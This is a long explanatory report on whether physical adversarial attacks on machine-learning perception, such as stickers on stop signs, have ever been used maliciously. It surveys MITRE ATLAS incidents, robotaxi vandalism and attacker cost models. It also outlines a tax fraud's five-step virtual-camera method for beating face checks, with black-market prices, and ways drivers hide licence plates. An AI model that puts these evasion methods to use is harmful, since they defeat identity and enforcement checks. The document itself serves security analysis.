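A robotaxi that stops for no reason can ask remote staff for help, but they do not always solve the problem. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck beside traffic cones that were not blocking its way. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come. The delay was more than ten minutes. Nobody had attacked the car, and Waymo has changed its software many times since. An attack that stopped many cars at once could also leave some waiting, because each remote worker on duty had roughly 43 cars to cover in February 2026, by Waymo's figures.

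Remote staff are even less useful against a hidden sign or obstacle, because the car would not ask for help. It has to catch this kind of error with its own sensors, map and software.

In a driver-assistance car, the human driver is the last safeguard, and how much the driver can do depends on how quickly the error takes effect. The driver usually has time to brake if the car misreads a stickered stop sign or accelerates gradually, as in McAfee's test. Steering errors leave less time. Nguyen and colleagues note that the dirt-like road patches Sato and colleagues designed against openpilot could push the car out of its lane before a driver had time to react.

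## Has anyone used one maliciously?

As of late 2026, there is no confirmed case of anyone maliciously fooling a deployed system with a computed pattern on a real object. People do deceive such systems, but the known cases involve simple means. Fraudsters have beaten face checks with fake videos and wigs, drivers hide their licence plates from cameras with plastic covers, and Russia has laid tyres on its bombers, possibly to confuse missiles.

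Would-be attackers have a large body of published research to draw on. According to RAND, a US research organisation, researchers published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks and defences between 2013 and 2020, though many of the proposed attacks have "questionable real-world relevance".

### What the incident records hold

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies of their use. The July 2026 release contains 68 case studies. MITRE classes 50 as exercises, in which researchers or security teams tested a system, and 18 as incidents.

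Only one of the 68 is a physical adversarial attack, and it was an exercise. In 2020, MITRE's own red team, which tests systems by attacking them, used physical objects to try to make a commercial face identification service give a particular wrong answer.

In four of the 18 incidents, someone set out to deceive software that checks images or faces.

| Incident | Method | Why it is not a physical adversarial example |
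|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Fraudsters sent in videos made from other people's photographs | Nothing stood in front of a real camera |
| ID.me identity checks, 2020–2021 | A man wore the same wig in a fake driving licence and a selfie | The software was right that the faces matched |
| Commercial phishing detector, 2022 | Attackers altered company logos by hand | The logos existed only on web pages |
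| Identity checks at financial services, 2024 | A group sold a tool that makes fake documents and selfie videos | The fakes imitate genuine ones and contain no pattern computed to cause an error |

The man in the wigs filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. A court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. He wore a disguise in front of a camera, but the fraud depended mainly on the fake licence.

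Of the cases in the catalogue, the phishing case comes closest to criminals using adversarial examples. Researchers at the security company Norton found the altered logos in the logs of a commercial product that detects fake web pages. The logos got past the model that compares logos, but other parts of the product flagged the pages. MITRE's main reference for the case is *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2023).

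MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile party has used it in a real incident. Altering an input by hand is graded as realized. The three methods that compute the alteration, using white-box access, black-box queries or transfer from a surrogate, are graded only as demonstrated. So are "physical countermeasures", which include printed stickers, T-shirts, disguises and decoys. That grade fits the evidence on printed patterns, but it looks low if wigs count as disguises.

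None of the 68 case studies in MITRE's catalogue concerns a vehicle. The catalogue omits even famous demonstrations such as Tencent's fake lane and McAfee's taped speed-limit sign, so it could also omit a malicious attack on a car. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection of harms involving AI, relies mainly on press reports, so it is unlikely to contain an attack that no reporter heard about.

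### Eight cases billed as real attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight alleged real-world cases using the strict definition described earlier, which requires that the target did not want the event and that someone intended harm. They took most cases from MITRE's catalogue and added well-known research that claimed to be practical. They left out cases that lacked a detailed independent account or relied on human effort alone, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse.

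| Case | Why it falls short, according to Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Malware disguised from the Cylance antivirus program | Outsiders reported it and the company responded |
| Copying a machine-translation service by querying it | Academic setting; no malice; an attacker would not get what they wanted |
| Clearview AI's face-recognition data left exposed online | Outsiders reported it and the company responded |
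| Printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academic setting; easier alternatives; an attacker would not get what they wanted |
| Emails that evade Proofpoint's spam filter | Outsiders reported it; an attacker would not get what they wanted |
| Chinese tax-office fraud | Ordinary security measures could largely have prevented it |
| Microsoft's Bing allegedly copying Google's search results | None of the six reasons applies |
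| Sound that fools a speaker-verification system | Academic setting; ordinary defences would work; an attacker would not get what they wanted |

Researchers were responsible for six of the eight cases. The other two were the tax fraud, which was the only crime, and the Bing case, a commercial dispute in which neither side needed machine learning to attack or defend. Microsoft denied the accusation.

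The hat is the only case with a printed pattern. Raff and colleagues note that the patch worked much less well on other face-recognition models, and that an obvious sticker on a hat may draw more attention to a wearer who is trying to avoid recognition. The objection about attention is a good one at a staffed checkpoint, but it is weaker for a camera that scans a crowd with nobody looking at the pictures.

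The attack on speaker verification was also physical, but it used sound. The attacker plays a computed noise while speaking, and the software accepts the attacker's voice as someone else's. The attack seemed to need a room of known size and contents, with the speaker at a set distance from the microphone. The first printed stop signs had much the same weakness.

Some of the six reasons concern whether an attack was worth making or preventing, not whether it happened. Better identity checks might have stopped the tax fraud, but the fraud still meets every part of the definition. An allegation that fails today could also come true later. Raff and colleagues first posted their review in June 2023, and none of its cases is more recent than 2021. MITRE has added many case studies since, but most of the newer ones involve chatbots and AI agents, and none is a malicious attack with a printed pattern.

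Raff and colleagues think the likely reason nobody has seen such attacks in the wild is that white-box access is hard to get. That can only be part of the explanation, since tape and projected signs have fooled cars without any access to the software.

### A tax fraud without a printed pattern

Two people in China set up a shell company and used a local government's tax system to issue false invoices from 2018 onwards. The system checked users' identities by face recognition. MITRE describes how they got past it:

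1. They bought personal details and high-resolution photographs of real people on an online black market.
2. They used the details to register accounts in those people's names.
3. They bought cheap phones with modified operating systems and installed a virtual camera, an app that passes a video file to other software as if the phone's camera had just filmed it.
4. They used another program to turn each photograph into a video of a face that blinked and moved.
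5. When the tax system asked for a live picture, the virtual camera supplied the video.

The check therefore never involved a real camera filming a real object, and the fraudsters avoided the problems with distance, lighting and printer colours that have troubled makers of physical adversarial examples since 2016. They gave the software a good imitation of the right face, which might have fooled a person as well, rather than a pattern computed to make it err.

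*The Living Dead*, a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists black-market prices of $5 for a set of identity photographs, $250 for a modified phone, and $300 for software and video lessons. A beginner could therefore get started for about $555. The talk also mentions two young men who hacked a local bank's face recognition in 2019 and opened 76 fake accounts.

MITRE and Raff and colleagues put the proceeds of the tax fraud at about $77 million. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives a similar figure, $76.2 million, but as the value of the fake invoices. The two fraudsters may have kept much less, because the value of a fake invoice is not what its issuer earns.

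Several organisations nevertheless describe this case as the kind of attack researchers study. MITRE (2023) calls it "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system" in a fact sheet, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it under "Adversarial Example". The label is defensible if it covers any input meant to deceive a model. But readers who know the term from stickers on stop signs could easily conclude that criminals have already made millions with such patterns, and this case provides no evidence of that.

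### Hidden licence plates

Drivers who hide their licence plates come closest to using physical adversarial examples routinely. They alter a real object to evade deployed camera systems and avoid tolls, fines or police attention. In New York, a joint task force of police and transport agencies has seized thousands of vehicles since 2024, many with covered, forged or missing plates.

Most of these tricks don't exploit a weakness in machine learning. A cover that blurs the plate works as mud would, making it unreadable to both cameras and people. An infrared filter is closer to an adversarial example, because it can leave the plate legible to a police officer but dark to a plate reader. Many plate readers shine infrared light at the plate, whose reflective surface sends it back to the camera, and the filter absorbs that light. This exploits a difference between the human eye and the camera,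 and it takes effect before a neural network processes the picture.

Reflective sprays are supposed to send back so much of a camera's flash that glare hides the characters on a license plate. Sellers advertise them for this purpose, which is evidence that people want the sprays but not that they work.

In 2025 the American musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan, a critic of police camera networks, publicly demonstrated computed license plate patterns that confuse plate-recognition software but leave the characters readable to people. These patterns fully qualify as physical adversarial examples. Most places already forbid obscuring a plate. Other drivers may have since tried the idea on the road, but that is conjecture.

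Malicious use would be hard to discover. If the pattern makes the software confuse an 8 with a B, the log will contain a wrong plate number that looks like one of the system's ordinary mistakes. If the software misses the plate, there will be no entry. The police would probably learn of the pattern only if they stopped the car for another reason and an officer knew what to look for.

### Tyres on bombers

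In 2023, satellite photographs showed car tyres covering the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at the Engels air base. Some observers thought Russia wanted to protect the aircraft from small drones, and others thought it wanted to disguise their outline from missiles that compare the view below with a stored picture. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the second explanation. She gave the tyres as an example of defeating image recognition, because many computer-vision models struggle to recognise an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

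There is good evidence that Russia put tyres on its aircraft, and a senior official has said that tyres can confuse models. It is still uncertain whether Russia used them for that reason, or whether they have ever made a weapon miss. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit several bombers, some of which had tyres on their wings. But pilots were steering the drones over a video link, reportedly with some help from software, so the raid is a poor test of whether tyres would fool an automatic seeker.

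Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields, which resembles an appearing attack. These paintings could mislead a person studying a satellite photograph as well as a machine, and armies used decoys and camouflage long before machine learning. Neither the tyres nor the paintings are known to involve any computation. The tyres would count as a physical adversarial example only if someone put them there to confuse a machine.

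Military use is probably less likely than criminal use to appear in public records. A country that had computed an adversarial pattern to protect its aircraft would want to keep it secret, and an enemy whose missiles missed because of it would have little reason to announce the failure.

### What 270 million miles without a known attack can show

For robotaxis, it is possible to put a number on the absence of known attacks. According to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and add about four million a week. Suppose that attacks happen independently of each other at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

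$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, dividing 3 by 270 million miles gives about 1.1 attacks per 100 million miles. If the true rate were higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of an attack by now. For scale, road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, though few attacks on a robotaxi would be fatal.

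At Waymo's current mileage, the bound works out to a little more than two attacks a year. So even if every assumption behind the calculation holds, the record rules out frequent attacks but not occasional ones.

One assumption is that every attack becomes publicly known. If only a share $q$ of them does, the bound rises to $3/(qn)$:

| Share of attacks that become known | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Attacks a year this would allow |
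|---|---|---|
| All | 1.1 | 2 |
| Half | 2.2 | 5 |
| One in ten | 11 | 23 |
| One in a hundred | 111 | 231 |

Nobody knows which row of the table is correct. Attackers who want attention would probably make an attack public, so the lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that they haven't carried one out. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has caused a crash and made it look like an accident.

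The calculation also covers only attacks that worked. A failed attack leaves no evidence except the sticker itself. In the rooftop tests, two of 30 attacks succeeded. If attempts on public roads had the same odds, there would still be about a 5% chance that 43 separate attempts all failed. This is only an illustration, because robotaxis differ from the cars on the roof, but dozens of people could have tried without anyone hearing of it.

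Miles are also an awkward unit. Tyre failures may happen at a fairly steady rate per mile, but an attacker chooses a place and a time. A single poster at a busy junction could affect hundreds of cars in a day, so the attacks would cluster, which violates the formula's assumption that they are independent.

The bound is even less useful for predicting the future. Waymo drove those 270 million miles with many versions of its software, and attackers had no tested method for fooling any of them. If someone published a pattern that reliably stopped its cars, the rate could rise within days, and no one could have predicted the rise from the earlier miles. Raff and colleagues expect a slower change, in which a company that improves only its ordinary security eventually leaves adversarial attacks as the easiest way in.

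Cars with driver assistance cover many more miles than robotaxis, but the lack of known attacks on these cars is weaker evidence that none have happened, because their drivers often correct an error without wondering what caused it.

### How an attack could pass for a fault

The effects of an attack look like ordinary errors. Cars with driver assistance sometimes brake for no visible reason even when nobody is attacking them. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla cars after 354 complaints about unexpected braking. If a printed poster had caused one of those events, the driver would probably have described it the same way as the other drivers did.

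The object may also pass for vandalism, as the stickers on the 2017 stop sign were meant to, or it may be gone by the time anyone looks. An attacker can peel off a sticker after an hour or turn off the projector that displays a false sign. If a car remembers signs, it may react to a false one that is no longer there, and a driver who stopped to look would find nothing.

To tell an attack from a fault, an investigator needs the camera images from just before the error, and preferably the perception software too. The investigator could then run the software on those images with the suspicious marking digitally replaced by a plain patch of the same size. If the error disappeared, the marking's pattern would be a likely cause. If it persisted, the marking might have covered too much of the sign, as the plain squares did in D'Urso and colleagues' experiment. Records from other cars would also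 help, since an attack should affect similar cars at the same place and stop when someone removes the object. But a faded or badly placed sign would also cause repeated errors in one place, so location alone is weak evidence of an attack.

A robotaxi company is well placed to investigate an attack because its cars carry many cameras and pass the same junctions repeatedly. In Denver, where a man has thrown eggs at Waymo's cars about 30 times, police have photographs and video of him and have identified the car he drove. But only the company can run its software on the recordings, so an outside investigator would need its cooperation or a legal order.

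Owners of ordinary cars have much less evidence to work with. The event data recorder in a US car stores figures such as speed and braking for the few seconds before a crash, but no images. A dashboard camera might show a strange poster, but not how the car's software interpreted it. The manufacturer may have received some camera footage, depending on the model and the owner's settings.

The cases in MITRE's catalogue suggest that malicious use may stay unknown unless the companies that hold the records go back over them. Norton's researchers found the altered logos in a product's logs, and an internal investigation at ID.me uncovered the man in the wigs.

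Companies that find an attack may prefer not to publicise it. MITRE offers protected or anonymised reporting partly for this reason, and some reports may never become public case studies. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, but this doesn't cover a car that brakes for a false sign without crashing.

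## Is it easier to use a cone or cover the sign?

A cone or a covered sign is easier for most purposes. People stop robotaxis by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet or standing in front of the car, and anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can pull it down. An adversarial sticker is worth the extra trouble only if the attacker needs cars to fail without people noticing anything wrong. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this in tests, but never all of it at once.

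### The knocked-over stop sign

The usual statement of this argument comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Well over fifty papers on defending classifiers had assumed an attacker who could make only tiny changes to a picture. Gilmer's team looked for a real product that such an attacker would sensibly target and found none. The papers' most common example was a stop sign, and the case against it has five premises:

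1. The attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign.
2. The attacker can reach the sign and can change it, or anything near it, as visibly as they like.
3. A computed sticker takes effort and expertise, and it may not transfer to the software in the car.
4. Covering the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knocking it over, takes no knowledge of machine learning. A knocked-over sign defeats the detector in any light and from any angle.
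5. An attacker prefers the easiest method that achieves the goal.

If all five premises hold, nobody would use an adversarial sticker. The rooftop tests support the premise about cost. The premise that simple sabotage always works holds for a detector but not for a robotaxi that has the sign on its map. But the map would also protect the robotaxi from a sticker.

The argument for simpler attacks is weaker when the attacker wants only automated cars to fail. A sticker might do that, but pulling down a stop sign endangers every driver, and people notice. In Florida in 1996, three young men died when their car entered a junction where the stop sign was down. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer, but they point out that an attacker who cannot be subtle can still succeed with something cruder.

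They also argue that a self-driving car needs to behave safely when a stop sign is missing, whatever the cause, because wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the signs they should have, and detectors miss a few ordinary signs. Training a model to resist small changes often makes it worse on ordinary pictures, which may be a bad trade. For one such model they discuss, the trade was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

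Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who claim a security motive to describe a realistic attacker and name at least one real system that the attacker would target. They praised a spam filter designed to handle deliberately misspelt words, because spammers really did misspell them. Four of the five authors thought that any model with ordinary errors gives an attacker something to exploit. The fifth, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed, arguing that security depends less on how many errors exist than on whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models.

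The team applied the same test to licence plates. If a driver makes a traffic camera misread a plate, a person may just look at the photograph, so the driver would do better with a clear spray, a retractable cover or fake mud. This argument is convincing for speeding tickets but less so for police networks that log thousands of plates, because nobody looks at most of those pictures.

### What people do to robotaxis

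In 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous activist group in San Francisco, posted a video showing that a cone on the bonnet disables a driverless car, as Taylor reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (2023). By late August the group had disabled cars this way dozens of times, according to MPR News' *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023). Members checked that nobody was inside, put a cone on the bonnet and cycled away. The car flashed its lights and stayed put until someone removed the cone.

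The group objected to companies using the city as a testing ground, and it began its protest before a state vote on letting Waymo and Cruise carry passengers at all hours. The regulator approved the expansion by three votes to one. Waymo called the cones vandalism and threatened to call the police, but neither company told MPR News why a cone stops the car. The car probably detects an obstacle touching its front and finds no safe way to move. One organiser called a car with a cone on it "a funny image that could captivate people", so an attack that nobody could see would have been useless to the group.

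Denver police link one man to about 30 eggings of Waymo robotaxis since the service began there in September 2026. He pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a robotaxi to stop it, boxes it in with cones and throws eggs at it. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, counts seven eggings in October alone. The man's motive is unclear, but his car belongs to a company that supplies vehicles to Lyft drivers, and Lyft competes with Waymo. Waymo has had to take cars out of service for cleaning. Stumpf puts the cost at up to $2,000, while Tangermann reports roughly $2,000 in total, which would be less than $70 per egging. Denver prosecutors doubted that a crime had occurred because they saw no damage.

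Attackers can stop a robotaxi without a cone. NBC Bay Area reported that in 2024 two men immobilised one by standing in front of it while they asked the passenger for her phone number. Waymo called such cases extremely rare. On 9 May 2026 two men attacked another robotaxi in San Francisco with a passenger inside. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), one man grabbed the bumper and the car stayed where it was. The passenger asked remote staff to move it, but they declined while the men smashed its windows. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes.

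Other people simply damage the cars:

- In 2024 prosecutors charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism for allegedly slashing Waymo tyres in San Francisco over three days. The cars' own cameras recorded the incidents, according to the OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024).
- In June 2025 people burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Fortune (2025) found it unclear whether they had singled out the cars or whether the cars were just in the way. Waymo suspended service in parts of the city.
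- In August 2025 another man in San Francisco faced four vandalism charges, announced in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025).
- In July 2026 police in Los Angeles arrested a man after a bystander filmed someone on top of a Waymo pulling devices off its roof, as *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports.

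A prankster also disrupted a robotaxi fleet without touching a car, by getting 50 Waymos ordered to the same San Francisco street (Fortune, 2026).

None of these methods depends on a perception error. A car that stops for a cone or a person has usually detected them correctly, and the attacker exploits the car's caution. This weakness is hard to remove because, as The Autopian argues, a car that could push past people who block it could also hurt them.

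These incidents are good evidence that people who want to stop or damage a robotaxi choose simple methods, but weaker evidence about people who want a car to run a stop sign, since nobody in these cases was trying to cause that.

### How common is interference?

There appears to be no systematic public count of deliberate interference with robotaxis. The cases above that include a number add up to at least 75 acts: 24 or more cones, 17 slashings, four other acts of vandalism and about 30 eggings. If the allegations are right, three men account for 51 of them. The true total must be higher, because these cases are only the ones that reached the press, the police or an activist group. A few persistent people can evidently cause much of the interference in a city, so the number of incidents may be a poor measure of how many people are hostile.

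Researchers have also studied how people treat driverless cars, mostly in milder situations. In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) fitted ordinary cars with fake lidar and "Driverless Vehicle" stickers and hid the driver under a costume that looked like a car seat. Over four years and five studies in three countries, they recorded ten cases of "griefing", an online gaming term for deliberate harassment, ranging from playful to aggressive. Such behaviour occurred in more than one country, but ten cases are too few to give a rate.

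In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) asked 998 drivers in China and South Korea how likely they were to do 11 aggressive things, such as overtaking a slow car on the wrong side. Half the drivers were told the other car was automated, and they reported a greater intention to bully it. In a 2022 talk, *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, Liu reported that this intention barely correlated with attitudes to automated cars (−0.087), so dislike of the technology explains little of it. He suggested that people may see bullying a cautious machine as less risky and less immoral.

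The evidence is mixed, however. Liu cites a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed was automated, and a study that found almost no difference. His own later survey found drivers equally willing to be polite to automated and conventional cars. In an online driving game described in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), people took the right of way from a self-driving car, but did so less often once the car's driving policy punished them for it.

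Most of this behaviour is opportunistic. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi relies on the car seeing them, whereas a physical adversarial example is meant to make the car misperceive what is there.

### Ordinary objects that mislead cars

Some everyday objects cause perception errors. In 2020 a driver filmed a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and beginning to slow down. In the same year, Nassi and colleagues inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement like those on digital billboards. A Tesla stopped for the sign, although it was visible for half a second or less.

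Clothes can have the same effect. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that many online shops sold shirts with road signs on them, and that self-driving cars would have to cope with people wearing them. A widely shared video from 2025 appears to show a Waymo car stopping for a man in a stop-sign T-shirt at the side of the road. The video alone doesn't establish whether the car stopped because of the shirt or because the man might step into the road.

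The best-known trap for self-driving cars is a 2017 artwork by the British artist James Bridle, who drew a ring of salt on the ground with a broken line on the outside and a solid line on the inside. Traffic rules allow a car to cross into the ring but not out of it. Bridle did not show that the ring would trap a commercially available car.

In 2025 the American YouTuber Mark Rober tested a car on sale, a Tesla Model Y, against a painted wall. He built the wall across a road, covered it with a picture of the road behind it, and drove the car towards it at about 40 mph with Autopilot on. The car went through the wall. A Lexus fitted with lidar, which the picture could not affect, stopped. Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot rather than Tesla's more advanced driving software, and that Autopilot had switched itself off just before the impact. When another YouTuber repeated the test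 with the newer software, an older Model Y again failed to detect the wall, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware stopped. The weakness was therefore real, but not every Tesla had it. A wall across a road also takes far more work to build than a sticker takes to apply, and it would endanger human drivers too.

The fake stop signs matter more to Gilmer's argument because they mislead a car without misleading people, who don't brake for a stop sign in an advertisement or on a shirt. For appearing attacks, then, someone who wants only machines to react may not need a computed pattern. The shirt has an innocent explanation, and its wearer can leave at any time. However, a car may stop for one shirt and ignore the next, so ordinary errors of this kind are less dependable than a tested pattern, which was Goodfellow's point.

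### What a sticker could do that a missing sign cannot

For hiding attacks, a computed sticker has four possible advantages over a bag or a spanner, and the evidence for each is uneven.

The best-supported advantage of an adversarial example over a cone or a covered sign is that it may mislead only machines. In the 2017 and 2018 experiments, people could still read the altered stop signs, and the signs in Chen and colleagues' car park kept their white letters while the detector missed them in nearly every frame. The advantage is less clear against commercial products. The two rooftop successes hid stop signs from car 2, but McAfee's tape on the 35 mph sign may well have misled people too.

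An adversarial pattern may look harmless. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* describes a hypothetical template that, with a can of spray paint, could make any detector classify a stop sign as a yield sign. The paper adds that people find it hard to tell whether a pattern is adversarial, so there might be no evidence of an attack. But the patterns that worked best on the road covered much or all of the sign, and most of Ma and colleagues' volunteers did not expect to see the team's false signs in daily life. Road crews also clean or replace defaced signs, whether or not the stickers were meant as an attack.

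An adversarial pattern may last for weeks on a sign, but no test described so far left one outdoors for that long. Most tests took place within a few hours, often in bright sun. Rain, dirt and fading would alter the colours, and one overcast morning might be enough to break the attack, whereas removing the sign works in any weather.

An adversarial pattern may fool only one make of car. The only evidence from production cars is accidental. In the rooftop tests, the two patterns that worked fooled car 2 but not car 1. An attacker could in principle use such a pattern to embarrass a particular manufacturer, which a bag over the sign could not do. Nobody has published a pattern designed to fool one production car but not others.

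So each advantage is plausible, and two of the four have some support on production cars. An attacker who needed all four at once would be relying on an untested combination.

### Computed patterns against plain ones

A sticker can also hide a sign by covering part of it. If plain tape of the same size works as well, the attacker needs no machine learning. Few studies include this comparison. Four that do, or come close, have mixed results.

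| Study | Target | Effect of plain material | Effect of computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Urso and colleagues | Sign detector on a miniature car, at 30 cm | White and black squares lowered confidence by 0.27 and 0.23 | Lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36 |
| McAfee | Sign reader in two 2016 Teslas | One strip of tape made a 35 sign read as 85 | Four stickers did the same |
| *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* | Person detector in a moving car | With a blank A4 sheet, detector still over 0.9 confident | Detector missed the person completely |
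| Wong and colleagues | Driving program TCP in a simulator | Car drove normally over random noise | Car stopped in all three trials |

On road signs, plain material did nearly as well as the computed pattern. The plain squares in D'Urso's experiment had 64% to 84% of the effect of the computed patches. For the pedestrian and the driving program, only the computed pattern worked. This is probably because a sign's information is in a small area, so covering part of it removes information the detector needs, while a blank sheet on someone's chest leaves the head, arms and legs in view. With two studies on each side, this explanation is only a guess.

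Gilmer and colleagues found something similar in a digital test. They took a handwritten-digit classifier that its designers had hardened against small changes, and that other researchers had failed to break within those limits. They then drew a single straight line at a random angle across each digit. This caused an error after a median of six tries, without access to the model's parameters.

Covering the sign may also explain part of the effect in larger studies. Hingun and colleagues' most damaging patches were two rectangles, each 10 by 20 inches. Together they would cover about 54% of a standard 30-inch American stop sign, while one 10-inch square would cover about 13%. The failure rates for these patches are measured against bare signs, so they combine the effect of the pattern with the effect of covering half the sign.

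If plain stickers cause most of the errors, Gilmer and colleagues were right that an attacker has little reason to compute a pattern. Signs could still be vulnerable, because people can usually recognise a half-covered stop sign from its shape, colour and position, so a few strips of tape might mislead cars without affecting human drivers. A vandal could then get the main advantage of computed stickers with plain tape. McAfee's result suggests that this was possible on some cars from 2016. Nobody appears to have published the direct test on current cars, which would need only one sign, one car, a set of computed stickers, and a plain set of the same size and colour.

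## Who would gain from such an attack?

On present evidence, few people would gain much by making a car misread a sign. It is hard to make money from a misreading, and most people with other motives would want an attack with more visible or more certain results.

### The attacker's sum

Say an outcome is worth $V$ to an attacker, and the attack has a probability $p$ of producing it. Preparation costs $C$ once, and each use costs a further $c$. With probability $q$ the attacker gets caught and pays a penalty worth $F$. Over $n$ uses, the expected gain is

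$$U(n) = n\,(pV - c - qF) - C$$

The attack makes sense only if the attacker would gain more from it than from any alternative, including simpler sabotage or doing nothing.

The probability $p$ is the chance that the attacker gets the result they want, so it can be far below the success rate in a research paper. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign in 80% of approaches, the car's other safeguards miss the error half the time, and another vehicle is crossing in one case in 20. The chance of a collision is then 2% per car. If 100 vulnerable cars pass in a day, the chance of at least one collision is 87%, assuming the approaches are independent. A sticker is therefore unlikely to work against a chosen car, but it is much more useful to an attacker who doesn't care whom they hurt.

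For example, suppose someone would pay $500 (an invented figure) each time a robotaxi stopped needlessly in their street. They could put a cone on its bonnet, or use a computer to design a poster that the car mistakes for a stop sign. The poster carries a smaller expected penalty because nobody has to stand next to the car.

| Per use | Cone | Poster that works half the time | Poster that works 90% of the time |
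|---|---|---|---|
| Chance × value | $475 | $250 | $450 |
| Materials | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Expected penalty (on a $5,000 fine) | $250 | $100 | $100 |
| Gain per use | $205 | $130 | $330 |
| Preparation, paid once | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The weaker poster never catches up with the cone, however often the attacker uses it, but the stronger one does after 24 uses. If somebody else has already found the strong pattern and preparation costs only $50, the poster beats the cone from the first use, $280 to $205. An ordinary printed stop sign would also need almost no preparation, so the computed poster has to beat that too.

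### Why many workable attacks never happen

Internet security has a similar puzzle, with many known weaknesses and much less harm than they seem to allow. By one estimate 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain the gap by looking at the attacker's accounts. Two billion users cannot each have a personal enemy. An attacker who wants money goes after a crowd and receives the average result, failures included. In slightly simplified notation, the expected gain is

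$$U = (1 - s)\sum_i p_i\,G_i - C$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that person $i$ falls for the attack, $G_i$ is what the attacker gets from that person, $C$ is the cost of attacking everyone, and $s$ is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud anyway.

An attacker would gain little by guessing that people use their dogs' names as bank passwords. Suppose 1% of people do, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account per million people tried. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they share that one account.

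Florêncio and Herley found several other reasons a workable attack can lose money, one of which closely resembles the argument about cones. Researchers had shown how to bypass the PIN on European bank cards, but thieves had little reason to use this method because European shops also accepted American cards, which had no such protection.

A car's object tracking, map and driver reduce an attacker's gain, much as a bank's fraud checks do. The average gain is also lower because traffic includes many makes of car, and an attack may not work on all of them.

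Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that profitable online crime usually depends on attacks that scale, meaning that reaching twice as many victims takes little more money or effort. Attacks that need physical presence don't scale, since getting close to a million people takes far more than getting close to one. A printed pattern falls in between, because it is computed only once and one poster reaches every passing car, but somebody has to put up each poster and risk being seen.

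Deceiving a car also brings in no money by itself. Herley writes of stolen passwords, "Turning access into money is a lot harder than it looks", and it is harder still to make money from a car that has stopped at an imaginary sign.

Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among targets worth attacking as among the rest. Cars are easier targets than bank accounts in this respect, because their make and model are visible from the pavement, although what they are carrying usually isn't.

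This reasoning covers only attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley deliberately left out attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as the patient, well-funded intruders who often work for governments. Several of the people who might attack a car have those motives.

### What attackers do online

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about actual attackers. The team, which included staff from Meta and Norton, argues that real attackers take the easiest route to their goal, which rarely involves the mathematical methods common in research papers.

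One case study describes how Facebook blocks spam in four layers. The company looks first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, and finally for forbidden content. Deep-learning models, the usual target in research, are used mostly in that last layer. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and so gets little feedback.

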